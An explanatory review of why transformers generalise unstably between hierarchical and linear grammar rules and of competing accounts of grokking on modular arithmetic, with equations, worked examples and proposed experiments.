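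This experiment helps to explain the jump between 99% and 100% right-branching copies. All its datasets have the same number of centre-embedded sentences, so some exposure to them isn't enough for a run to commit to a rule. However, datasets with more trees also cover more of the test structures, so exposure to those particular structures could still explain part of the effect. The tree-edit results suggest that coverage isn't the whole explanation, at least for the hierarchical rule, because networks trained on sufficiently diverse data also succeed on structures far from those in training. A more direct test would compare training sets that have the same number of trees but differ in how close those trees are to the test sentences.

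### How far the causal claim reaches

The published paper's title states that data drive unstable generalisation, and in one sense the experiments support this well. Within each task, Qin and colleagues changed the data directly and kept the architecture, training settings and seeds the same. With 50 seeds per dataset, runs strongly favoured the hierarchical rule on one dataset and consistently scored 0% on another, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

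Their explanation in terms of competition is less secure. The competitors are the linear and hierarchical rules in the mixture experiments, but a general rule and memorised structures in the diversity experiments. In their published abstract, Qin and colleagues place intermediate complexity and intermediate diversity in one "unstable regime" because both produce swings during training and differences between seeds. But similar symptoms can have different causes, and OOD scores alone can't show that two solutions are competing inside a network. Evidence for coexisting subnetworks has to come from examining the insides of the trained models.

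The numerical boundaries probably don't carry over to other data. All the sentences came from a small artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 72 words, and a threshold of 50 trees has no obvious equivalent in ordinary text. Artificial data lets researchers change one property while holding others constant, which is much harder with natural language, but it leaves out most of what natural sentences contain, including cues from meaning.

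*How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on transcripts of speech to children, similar in amount and content to what a child hears. Both kinds of network predicted the words of such speech well, but their behaviour on yes/no questions fitted the linear rule better than the hierarchical one. This doesn't contradict Qin and colleagues, because speech to children may contain too few centre embeddings, or too little variety among them, to favour the hierarchical rule. But the benefit they found with artificial data may not appear when centre embeddings are only as common as they are in speech to children.

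The question matters to linguists because they have long disagreed about which sentences a learner needs. Kenneth Wexler argued that all the syntactic rules of English can be learned from sentences with a limited depth of embedding. David Lightfoot argued that a child can learn a particular rule from even simpler sentences. Qin and colleagues see support for both positions. Their networks came to favour the hierarchical rule only when the data contained centre embeddings, but these could be in the copied statements rather than the questions. These results show what one type of network can learn from such data, and children may have other biases.

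Even the most favourable data didn't make every run settle. Some runs stayed unstable when all the copied statements had centre embeddings, and none of the five mixtures eliminated unstable runs. In later work, Zhao and colleagues also found that grammatical generalisation differed between seeds. The data can change the proportion of runs that settle, but which runs settle still depends on chance.

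## How can held-out accuracy swing while the training loss stays flat?

OOD accuracy can swing while the training loss stays flat only if changes to the weights alter the network's answers on the OOD test but not on the training examples. Experiments on trained networks give good reason to think such changes are possible. Explanations for what keeps pushing the weights back and forth are still mostly conjecture.

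### An illustration with two numbers

The following illustrative model doesn't describe any trained network. Suppose a network is turning a statement with two auxiliaries into a question and has to choose which auxiliary goes first. Let $h$ be its support for the hierarchical rule's answer and $l$ its support for the linear rule's answer.

On a training question both rules pick the same auxiliary, so that auxiliary scores $h+l$ and the other scores 0. With the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, the loss on this word is

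$$L=\log\left(1+e^{-(h+l)}\right).$$

On an OOD question the rules disagree. The main auxiliary scores $h$, the first auxiliary scores $l$, and the probability of the correct answer is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(h-l)}}.$$

| $h$ | $l$ | Loss on a training question | Probability of the correct OOD answer | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.000045 | 99.97% | 100% |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.000045 | 73% | 100% |
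| 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.000045 | 27% | 0% |
| 1 | 9 | 0.000045 | 0.03% | 0% |

The training loss depends only on the sum $h+l$, while OOD accuracy depends only on which of $h$ and $l$ is larger. Plain gradient descent on the training questions would raise $h$ and $l$ by equal amounts, so $h-l$ would keep its initial value.

Now suppose that support has a cost, as it would under weight decay, and that one rule needs larger weights than the other. Training then also tries to keep $c_h h^2 + c_l l^2$ small. If $h+l$ is held at 10, the minimum is at

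$$h=\frac{10\,c_l}{c_h+c_l},\qquad l=\frac{10\,c_h}{c_h+c_l}.$$

With $c_h=0.5$ and $c_l=1.5$, the hierarchical rule is well ahead, at 7.5 against 2.5. With $c_h=0.9$ and $c_l=1.1$, its lead narrows to 5.5 against 4.5. The total penalty is then 49.5, compared with 50 when the rules are tied, so a change that raises the penalty by only 1% brings the network to the point where its answers flip.

Many answers can flip at once if the test sentences have similar values of $h-l$. Suppose $h-l$ is normally distributed across the sentences, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the network gets about 98% right. Moving one unit of support from $h$ to $l$ lowers the mean to −1, and accuracy falls to about 2%. If the standard deviation were 5, the same move would only lower accuracy from about 58% to 42%. Swings between 0% and 100% therefore suggest that $h-l$ is similar for most test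 sentences.

The illustration omits several things, most importantly the copied statements. Their words also contribute to the loss, and statements with centre embeddings favour the hierarchical rule, so the full training loss depends at least a little on $h-l$. Real networks also don't store $h$ and $l$ as separate numbers, and changing a weight may affect both rules. Qin and colleagues list no weight decay in their training settings, so the penalty stands in for anything that makes one rule easier to maintain. Finally, the illustration has a single resting point. It shows why a small push could have a large effect but doesn't identify the source of the push.

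### Both rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues looked for separate parts of a trained network that carry out the two rules. Their question-formation network had six layers with eight attention heads each. They attached a gate to each head that removed the head's output when closed. They then froze the network's weights and trained only the gates for 10,000 steps, with a penalty on the number of open gates. At the end, every gate was fully open or fully closed.

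They ran this search with three different goals. When they aimed for a low loss on the training questions, they could remove about 80% of the heads without reducing ID accuracy. Aiming for a low loss on 100 OOD sentences left a subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule. Lowering the loss on the training questions while raising it on the same 100 OOD sentences left a subnetwork that followed the linear rule.

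In the longer version of their study, Ahuja and colleagues repeat the search every 1,000 steps. They find a linear subnetwork from about step 6,000 and a hierarchical one from about step 9,000, well before the full network follows the hierarchical rule. From then on, they can find both even as the full network moves towards that rule, apart from occasional failures to isolate the linear rule in the first third of training. Much of the late rise in OOD accuracy may therefore come from a shift in influence between existing subnetworks.

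The search uses OOD answers to choose among about 280 trillion possible subsets of heads, given 48 gates. It might therefore assemble a rule from parts that don't normally work together. Ahuja and colleagues ran the same searches on networks with random weights, and accuracy stayed at 25%. This shows that gates alone can't produce a rule, but it doesn't settle whether the search assembles one in trained networks, because random networks contain no useful parts to combine.

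In a better control, which used trained networks, Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 ambiguous ones. They then found no linear subnetwork, even after trying 128 combinations of pruning settings. When the added examples fit only the linear rule, no subnetwork scored 100% on both the ID and OOD tests.

If the idea behind the illustration is right, adding examples on which the rules disagree should stop the swings, because the loss then depends on $h-l$. With the added hierarchical examples, the full network reached perfect OOD accuracy after a few thousand steps and stayed there. Ambiguity therefore seems necessary for the swings in this task, although it may not be sufficient.

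Networks with four or 16 heads per layer gave similar pruning results, but networks with one head per layer did not. On average over five seeds, pruning could isolate neither rule in the one-head networks, yet they scored about 70% on the OOD test, compared with 60% for networks with four heads. The method may be too coarse, since six heads allow only 64 subsets, and if both rules use the same head, opening or closing it can't separate them. Alternatively, these networks may work differently.

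Pruning shows that a network contains a subnetwork for each rule, but not that swings in accuracy come from changes in the balance between them. Testing this would require pruning checkpoints from just before and just after a swing in the same run, and measuring how strongly each subnetwork affects the full network's answer.

### What favours the hierarchical rule?

In the illustration only an invented cost favours either rule. Ahuja and colleagues looked for a real source of preference by comparing five training objectives, which differ in what the network has to predict:

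- **Language modelling:** every word of the statement and the question.
- **Sequence-to-sequence:** the question only, in an encoder-decoder network.
- **Prefix language modelling:** the question only, in a decoder-only network.
- **Classification:** only which of the four auxiliaries should come first.
- **Cloze completion:** the words missing from blanks wherever an auxiliary could stand.

Nearly all the networks reached close to 100% ID accuracy, but only language modelling gave high OOD accuracy on all five tasks. Sequence-to-sequence training also did well on tense inflection, as did prefix language modelling on turning active sentences into passive ones. With suitable settings, prefix language modelling matched full language modelling on German questions too, so predicting the input sentence helps but isn't always necessary.

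The effect also appeared in a two-layer recurrent network. Ahuja and colleagues trained it on question formation, and it followed the hierarchical rule when trained by language modelling but not when trained on the question alone.

To explain why predicting whole sentences might favour the hierarchical rule, they compared two grammars as descriptions of the training data. They used a simplified agreement task, in which the network reads a phrase such as "my zebra by the yak" and continues with a verb. One grammar builds sentences out of nested phrases and makes each verb agree with its subject. The other adds one word at a time and makes the verb agree with the most recent noun. For a grammar $G$ and data $D$, Bayes' rule gives

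$$\log p(G\mid D)=\log p(G)+\log p(D\mid G)+\text{constant}.$$

$\log p(G)$ is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules, and $\log p(D\mid G)$ is higher for grammars that fit the data more closely. Ahuja and colleagues calculated both terms for a varied dataset with 120 sentence types and a simple one with 12. They included a third grammar in which any type of word can follow any other.

| Data | Grammar | Simplicity | Fit | Total |
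|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 types | Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | **−1006** |
| 120 types | Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 |
| 120 types | Any order | −58 | −2297 | −2355 |
| 12 types | Hierarchical | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| 12 types | Linear | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| 12 types | Any order | −51 | −121 | **−172** |

On the varied data, the linear grammar fits slightly better than the hierarchical one but needs 63 rules instead of 38. Transformers trained on this data scored close to 100% on the OOD test. On the simple data, the any-order grammar does best, and transformers scored about 50%, showing no preference between the two agreement rules.

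Ahuja and colleagues tried 49 versions of the simplicity measure, and the ranking held for all of them. The size of the lead is less robust, because they wrote the grammars by hand. When they used an algorithm to simplify the grammars, the hierarchical grammar's lead on the varied data shrank from 229 to 67.

The evidence is also only a correlation across two datasets. Only the varied dataset contains relative clauses, so the two differ in more than the number of sentence types. The result therefore fits Qin and colleagues' account of complexity and diversity equally well.

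Qin and colleagues object that this explains neither the delay nor the variation between seeds. Their objection follows from the calculation, because a grammar's total depends only on the training data, which are the same for every seed and at every step. The total could help explain which rule models tend to learn, but not when a particular run will learn it or why the run might later lose it. Ahuja and colleagues themselves list the delay as unexplained.

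### The slingshot effect

The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, is a possible source of the missing push. All of these transformers were trained with Adam, which changes each weight $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, often $10^{-8}$. If all gradients become a thousand times smaller, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ shrink by the same factor, so the step hardly changes unless $\sqrt{v}$ is close to $\epsilon$. The weights can therefore keep changing nearly as fast after the loss has flattened as they did before.

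In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) described a cycle that can follow. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular division without weight decay. It fitted the training data within about 300 steps, but its accuracy on unseen equations began to improve only after 100,000 steps. In between, the weights of the last layer repeatedly grew quickly until the training loss spiked, then stopped growing for a while. The network's internal representations changed mostly around the spikes, and accuracy on unseen equations often jumped at the same time.

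Thilak and colleagues saw these cycles with Adam and two related optimisers, but not with ordinary gradient descent. When they raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$, the cycles disappeared and the model still had not generalised after 500,000 steps. They suspected that the weights were being pushed out of steeply curved regions of the loss, but said they had no satisfactory theory.

Later work traced the spikes to rounding. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) suggested a link but did not confirm it, and Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Grokking or Glitching?*. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, once the wrong answers have a combined probability below about 6 in 100 million, the computer rounds the probability of the correct answer to exactly 1. The correct answer's gradient then becomes zero, while the gradients for the wrong answers stay slightly above zero.

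Such small gradients make Adam's $v$ shrink. When the predictions for some examples later become a little less certain, their full gradient returns at once, and Adam divides it by a very small number. Liu and colleagues found that the resulting weight changes were typically about 50 times larger than those just before. Calculating only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic was enough to remove the spikes. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) removed them in 32-bit arithmetic by rewriting the loss formula to avoid the rounding.

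The spikes don't always help. On one arithmetic task without weight decay, Barron and colleagues saw test accuracy fall from 61% to 23% after a spike, while networks with the corrected formula reached 85%. On another task with weight decay, networks reached 94% with the standard formula and 100% with the corrected one. Late generalisation doesn't require spikes either, since *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports many one-layer networks that grokked with weight decay and no slingshots.

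A jump of this kind could also flip a network between two grammar rules, but the usual slingshot fits the grammar experiments poorly. It produces large spikes in the training loss, whereas Qin and colleagues describe their loss as stable. It also requires the gradients to almost vanish, and the unpredictable words in the statements keep them sizeable.

A milder form is still possible. Liu and colleagues found that when rounding affects only some predictions, it can inflate the weights without causing visible spikes. In a grammar network, the auxiliary at the start of the question could be one of these predictions.

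### Gradient noise and step size

Each training step uses only eight examples, so its gradient differs from the average over the whole training set. Ahuja and colleagues cite a conjecture by Beren Millidge that this noise makes a network move at random among solutions with equally low training loss until it reaches one that generalises. If nothing kept it there, it could move away again.

In the two-number illustration, every ambiguous question pushes $h$ and $l$ equally, so noise from the questions wouldn't have this effect. The noise would have to come from other words, whose gradients change weights that the two rules also use. The unpredictable words in the statements are a plausible source.

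The falling learning rate limits how much noise can explain. Suppose the rate falls steadily to zero and the random moves at different steps are independent, each with a variance proportional to the square of the learning rate. The share of the total variance that is still to come after a fraction $f$ of training is then

$$\frac{\int_f^1 (1-x)^2\,dx}{\int_0^1 (1-x)^2\,dx}=(1-f)^3.$$

Only 1/27 of it, or about 4%, falls in the last third of training. Yet Qin and colleagues report that some seeds remain unstable throughout. Noise could still be responsible if those runs are so close to a tie that small moves can flip them, but the swings should die out in runs with a clear winner.

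Steps that are too large could also cause oscillation without any noise. If the loss along some direction is $\frac{1}{2}ax^2$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $x$ to $(1-\eta a)x$. When the curvature $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step takes $x$ to the other side of the minimum and farther from it than before. Thilak and colleagues discuss two known effects of this kind, but researchers had described both for plain gradient descent, and one occurs early in training.

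Overshooting happens where the loss is steep, so it should show up in the training loss. The difference between $h$ and $l$ lies in a direction where the loss is nearly flat, so overshooting could explain the OOD swings only indirectly, if movement in a steep direction also disturbed the balance between the rules. A falling learning rate should also suppress overshooting, unless the curvature rises enough to compensate.

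### Experiments that would separate the explanations

On structural tasks, researchers have directly tested the effects of ambiguity, the training objective and the data mixture. The evidence on the optimiser is much weaker, showing only that some runs stay unstable as the learning rate falls. The slingshot experiments used arithmetic, images, artificial clusters of points and web text.

A first test, which would need no further training, is to measure the training-loss barrier between two checkpoints from either side of a swing, as Juneja and colleagues did with separate networks. If the loss stays low along the whole path between the checkpoints, the two rules lie in one flat region and the network can drift between them. A high barrier would suggest that the network jumps suddenly from one rule to the other.

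To identify the push, researchers could copy a checkpoint from an unstable run, including Adam's running averages, and continue training under different conditions. The table gives rough predictions for the OOD swings.

| Change | If rounding causes the swings | If gradient noise does | If overshooting does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the loss in 64-bit arithmetic | They stop | No change | No change |
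| Use 512 examples per step instead of 8, with Adam's $v$ frozen in both cases | They are absent in both cases | They become much weaker | Little change |
| Cut the learning rate to a tenth and take ten times as many steps | They may continue with smaller jumps | Drift falls to about a third | They stop, unless curvature rises |

Freezing $v$ matters in the second row because larger batches make noisy gradients smaller, and Adam would otherwise divide them by a smaller $\sqrt{v}$, restoring much of the original step size. A larger batch might then appear to have no effect even if noise were the cause.

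Each condition would need many copies with different example orders, since a single copy might settle by chance. It would also help to record the loss on the question's first word separately, since small changes in it can be hard to see in the total, and to record it at every step, so that a brief spike isn't missed.

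## What causes grokking on arithmetic tasks?

Researchers have studied grokking much more closely on arithmetic than on grammar. They have worked out in detail what some of the networks learn, but they still disagree about why generalisation takes so long.

### The original experiments

Power and colleagues trained a network on part of the table for an operation such as division modulo 97, then tested it on the missing entries. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol that carried no information about order or size, so the network had to learn how the numbers were related from the training equations alone.

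Their two-layer transformer used vectors of 128 numbers and had about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. In the division run, accuracy on the unseen equations improved little until about step 100,000, long after the network had fitted the training equations. The loss on the unseen equations rose for most of that time, so the network was assigning higher probability to its wrong answers.

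The delay depended strongly on the amount of training data. In one task, the network had to combine two rearrangements of five objects, which gives a table of 14,400 equations. When the training set covered 25% to 30% of the table, reducing its coverage by one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. Reducing coverage from 30% to 25% therefore multiplied the median time by between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training equations changed much less. With large training sets, accuracy on the training and test equations rose almost together, so grokking did not occur.

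Some operations never generalised. For $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the network only memorised its training equations, even when they made up 95% of the table.

Power and colleagues found that weight decay helped most, but noise in the training steps also helped. A penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero worked almost as well as weight decay, which suggests that small weights explain only part of the benefit.

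### The algorithm for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, with strong weight decay. Each epoch was a single step on the whole training set. The network soon fitted its training sums, but its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

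The network treats addition as rotation around a circle, much as a clock does when three hours after 11 comes out as 2. For a modulus $P$, it places the number $a$ at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, or how many times the numbers from 0 to $P$ go round the circle. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the angles of $a$, $b$ and a possible answer $c$, it combines the positions of $a$ and $b$ using two standard identities:

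$$\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B,$$

$$\sin(A+B)=\sin A\cos B+\cos A\sin B.$$

It then scores every possible answer $c$ by

$$\cos(A+B-C)=\cos(A+B)\cos C+\sin(A+B)\sin C.$$

This score is highest when $c$ is at the same position on the circle as $a+b$. Sums past the top of the number range wrap around the circle, so the algorithm needs no separate step for the modulus.

A small example is $5+4$ modulo 7, at frequency 1. One step round the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give

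$$\cos:\ (-0.22)(-0.90)-(-0.97)(-0.43)\approx-0.22,$$

$$\sin:\ (-0.97)(-0.90)+(-0.22)(-0.43)\approx 0.97.$$

These are the cosine and sine for 2, the right answer, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The scores are as follows.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers, one frequency separates the answers poorly. At frequency 14, for example, the right answer scores 1 and an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied combines five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score only 1.4.

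Several checks support this reading of the network. Cosines of this form, at the five frequencies, account for 95% of the variance in its output scores. Removing any one of these frequencies from the output clearly raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten signals that carry the cosines and sines to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

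Other networks may add differently. Ootani looked for the circle in the number vectors of a transformer with 12,000 weights and didn't find it, even though the network generalised. Its output scores were periodic, but any network that does modular addition correctly will show some periodicity in its answers. Ootani also cites work from 2023 which found that trained networks can use either this "clock" algorithm or another called "pizza".

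### Progress before the jump in accuracy

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. Their restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the output, so it measures how well the network would do with the addition algorithm alone. Their excluded loss, measured on the training sums, removes only those frequencies. It is low if the network can still answer the sums from memory.

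| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall, but restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly, restricted loss keeps falling and the weights shrink sharply |

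So the algorithm forms gradually over about 8,000 epochs, while the ordinary loss curves show no sign of it. Accuracy on unseen sums jumps afterwards, as weight decay removes the memorised answers that had interfered with the algorithm. This is good evidence against the idea that the network finds the right solution by random search.

These measures can't forecast when a new network will grok, because researchers would need to know the algorithm before the network had learned it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in its review of the field that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

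Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, propose a measure that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. It describes how evenly a network's internal vectors spread over the available directions. If $p_i$ is the share of their variance along direction $i$ out of $d$, the measure is

$$\tilde H=-\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\log p_i.$$

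It is 1 if the variance is the same in all directions and 0 if all the variance is in one direction. In ten runs on modular arithmetic, it fell below about 0.61 before test accuracy reached 99%, on average 1,020 steps earlier. But it also fell in networks without attention that never grokked, so a drop is at most a sign that grokking may follow.

### Circuit efficiency

Nanda and colleagues show what replaces memorisation but not why the replacement happens. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay favours whichever solution gets more out of small weights. They assume that the network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms. One memorises the training examples, and the other computes the answer by a general method. Training minimises

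$$L=L_{\text{answers}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{answers}}$ is the usual loss, $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of weight decay. A circuit is more efficient if it can give the right answer the same score with smaller weights.

Grokking then requires the general circuit to be both more efficient and slower to learn than the memorising one. The network memorises first because that is quicker. Once its training answers are right, it can still lower $L$ by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one.

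The memorising circuit has to store every new example, so the squared weight norm it needs should rise with the size of the training set, while the norm the general circuit needs stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that the general circuit needs a squared norm of 60 and memorising needs 0.03 for each example. The two are equal at 2,000 examples, and memorising needs the smaller norm below that size and the larger norm above it. Varma and colleagues call this crossing point the critical dataset size. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the crossing point shouldn't move.

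Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They first trained networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and found that larger training sets needed larger weights to reach the same scores. In networks that used the trigonometric algorithm, the size of the weights needed did not depend on the size of the training set.

Next, they trained a network on the full table until it answered every sum correctly, then continued training it on only a small part of the table. If that part was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The drop was sharp and occurred at almost the same dataset size whatever the strength of weight decay. This strongly supports the theory, because the network lost a perfect solution without being trained on any new data that could have overwritten it.

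Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues looked for such cases by training 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums each. They found at least six with what they call semi-grokking, a late rise to middling accuracy, which settled at 83% in one network. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. These results support the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory also allowed for a network to end up with only one of the circuits.

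In 2026, Ootani found a related threshold in the tiny transformer. The task was to compute $a\cdot b+c\cdot d$, with 10,000 possible inputs and ten seeds per condition. With 2,000 training examples, all ten runs generalised modulo 8, but only four did modulo 10. With 3,000 examples, all ten runs generalised for both moduli, so the task with more possible answers needed more data for every run to generalise.

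Ootani attributes this threshold to the critical dataset size, but the two may not be the same. The critical size determines which circuit the network ends up using if training continues for long enough. Ootani stopped after at most 1,500 epochs, so some of the failed runs might have generalised later. Varma and colleagues put the critical size well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had shown grokking, which suggests that in practice, as datasets shrink, generalisation becomes too slow to observe before they reach the critical size.

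The theory's main weakness is its reliance on weight decay, since grokking also occurs without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself mildly favours efficient circuits, which would push training in the same direction as weight decay. They assume that the general circuit forms slowly without explaining why, so their theory only partly explains the delay.

### Weight norm

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the total size of the weights, without distinguishing between circuits. They fixed the weight norm at a value $w$ and searched for the weights with the lowest training loss at that norm:

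$$\theta^*(w)=\arg\min_{\lVert\theta\rVert=w}L_{\text{train}}(\theta).$$

They then plotted the training and test losses of these solutions against $w$. The training loss is high when the norm is too small and close to zero above a certain norm, so its curve is L-shaped. The test loss is U-shaped, because networks with very large weights fit the training data but do badly on new examples. A network that starts with large weights will therefore find a nearby solution that fits only the training data. The training loss then changes the weights very little, so the network generalises only after weight decay has shrunk them to the right range.

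If the delay depends on the starting weights, changing them should create or remove it. Liu and colleagues produced grokking in a network that recognises handwritten digits by enlarging its starting weights and training it on 1,000 images instead of 60,000. They produced a weaker form on film reviews, where a network with starting weights six times the usual size fitted its training data within 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000. When they gave a transformer smaller starting weights on modular addition and held the weight norm constant throughout training, accuracy on the training and test sums rose almost together.

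Their account also predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, and this held approximately on modular addition over two orders of magnitude.

Ootani's two studies from 2026 give this explanation more mixed support. Very strong weight decay should do harm, because it makes the weights too small to fit the data. In the first study, the share of runs that grokked rose from 20% to 90% as weight decay increased, then fell to 0%. Ootani presented this as a reproduction of *Omnigrok*, but the transformer had been pretrained on web text. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) trained networks with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million weights from scratch. At every size, all 12 runs grokked at weight decays of 0.1 and 0.3, so the decline did not recur over the range tested. The effect of weak weight decay was clearer. At 0.01, 10 of 12 runs grokked in the smallest network,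 8 in the middle one and 1 in the largest.

A more serious problem is that some networks grok while their weights are growing. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay. A falling weight norm therefore can't be necessary for grokking in general, although it may control the delay in networks trained with weight decay.

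Truong and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the weight norm from that of changes in the network's internal vectors. They mixed those vectors during training to keep them spread out, and rescaled the weights so that the norm changed as usual. Of 30 runs, 28 still grokked, but about 8,300 steps later on average, so the norm alone evidently doesn't determine when grokking happens. The delay may not be due to the spread of the vectors, though, because mixing them could disrupt learning in other ways. The paper also needs careful reading, because it reports a correlation of −0.248 with a confidence interval of −0.049 to 0.050, which excludes the estimate itself.

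*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation as still unclear, which seems fair.

### From lazy to rich learning

Kumar and colleagues trace the delay to how the network represents its inputs. A network can sometimes fit its training data with only tiny changes to its weights. Its output for an input $x$ is then approximately

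$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0),$$

where $w_0$ are the starting weights. The gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ acts as a fixed list of features of the input, and training only decides how much weight each feature gets. Researchers call this lazy learning. In rich learning, the weights move far enough to change the features themselves.

Random starting features are usually poor for arithmetic. A network that learns lazily can use them to fit the training examples but not to predict new ones. On this account, grokking happens when a network first fits its training data lazily and then slowly develops better features.

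On this account, grokking should depend on how lazy the network is. Kumar and colleagues controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant. If the constant is 100, a change of 0.01 in the output before multiplication changes the final output by 1, so the weights hardly need to move. Larger constants lengthened the delay in generalisation, and small ones removed it.

Kumar and colleagues analysed a simple problem in which the target is the square of one hidden combination of $D$ input numbers. A lazy learner needs on the order of $D^2$ examples, while one that learns features needs on the order of $D$. With $D=100$, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100. Between these amounts, a network can generalise only if it learns features, and a network that starts as a lazy learner does so late. With enough data the delay disappears, as it did in Power and colleagues' experiments.

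This experiment used plain gradient descent with no weight decay, and the weight norm rose during training. Neither *Omnigrok* nor circuit efficiency, as originally stated, can explain grokking under these conditions. The experiment also rules out the slingshot cycles of Adam and similar optimisers as a general cause of grokking.

Kumar and colleagues can also explain why the approach in *Omnigrok* worked so well. Large starting weights are one way to make a network lazy. Scaling up the output is another, and it also produces grokking without changing the starting weights. On this view, the starting norm matters because it affects feature learning. The two accounts still differ on whether the norm has to fall for grokking to occur, and the evidence on that point favours Kumar and colleagues.

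They found that changing the output scale was enough to remove grokking in the kind of one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. But their mathematical analysis covers a much simpler network, and they say the theory of adaptive optimisers such as Adam is less well understood. The analysis also does not explain why weight decay is so often needed in practice.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase in which the network reaches the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift among solutions that fit the training data equally well. Weight decay can start or speed up this drift, which leads towards solutions with smaller weights. In this account, the weight norm and feature learning are two aspects of one process when weight decay is present. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as a sign of poor initialisation and lists several ways to avoid the delay, including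 smaller starting weights, a smaller output scale and larger target values.

### Rounding errors in the softmax

Small training sets rarely lead to grokking without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, by Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, attributes this to rounding error in the softmax function, which networks usually use to turn scores into probabilities. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The rounding error, which also causes the slingshot spikes, sets the right answer's gradient to zero. Prieto and colleagues call this rounding error softmax collapse.

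Researchers trained a network without weight decay on addition modulo 113 and recorded how many training examples had collapsed. With enough data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when collapse set in. Using more precise 64-bit arithmetic delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further. With less data, the network fitted its examples sooner, and collapse set in before it had generalised at all. Setting the right answer's gradient to zero by hand had much the same effect as collapse, which is good evidence that collapse stops generalisation by removing that gradient.

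As a remedy, they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

$$s(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } x\ge 0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x<0.\end{cases}$$

With this change, networks grokked on modular addition without weight decay, using 40% of the table. The same set-up with the ordinary softmax never rose above chance. The weight norm increased substantially as the networks generalised, which is further evidence that grokking doesn't require it to fall.

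Prieto and colleagues also propose an explanation for the delay. A network that answers every training example correctly can lower its loss by scaling up all its scores. If the right answer scores 10 higher than each of 112 wrong ones, the loss is about 0.005. Doubling every score cuts it to about 0.0000002 without changing any answer. They found that, after the network had fitted the training data, the gradients pointed largely in this direction, so most of each step went into increasing the scores and little into finding a better solution. When they removed this part of the gradient, networks generalised quickly, without a long period of overfitting.

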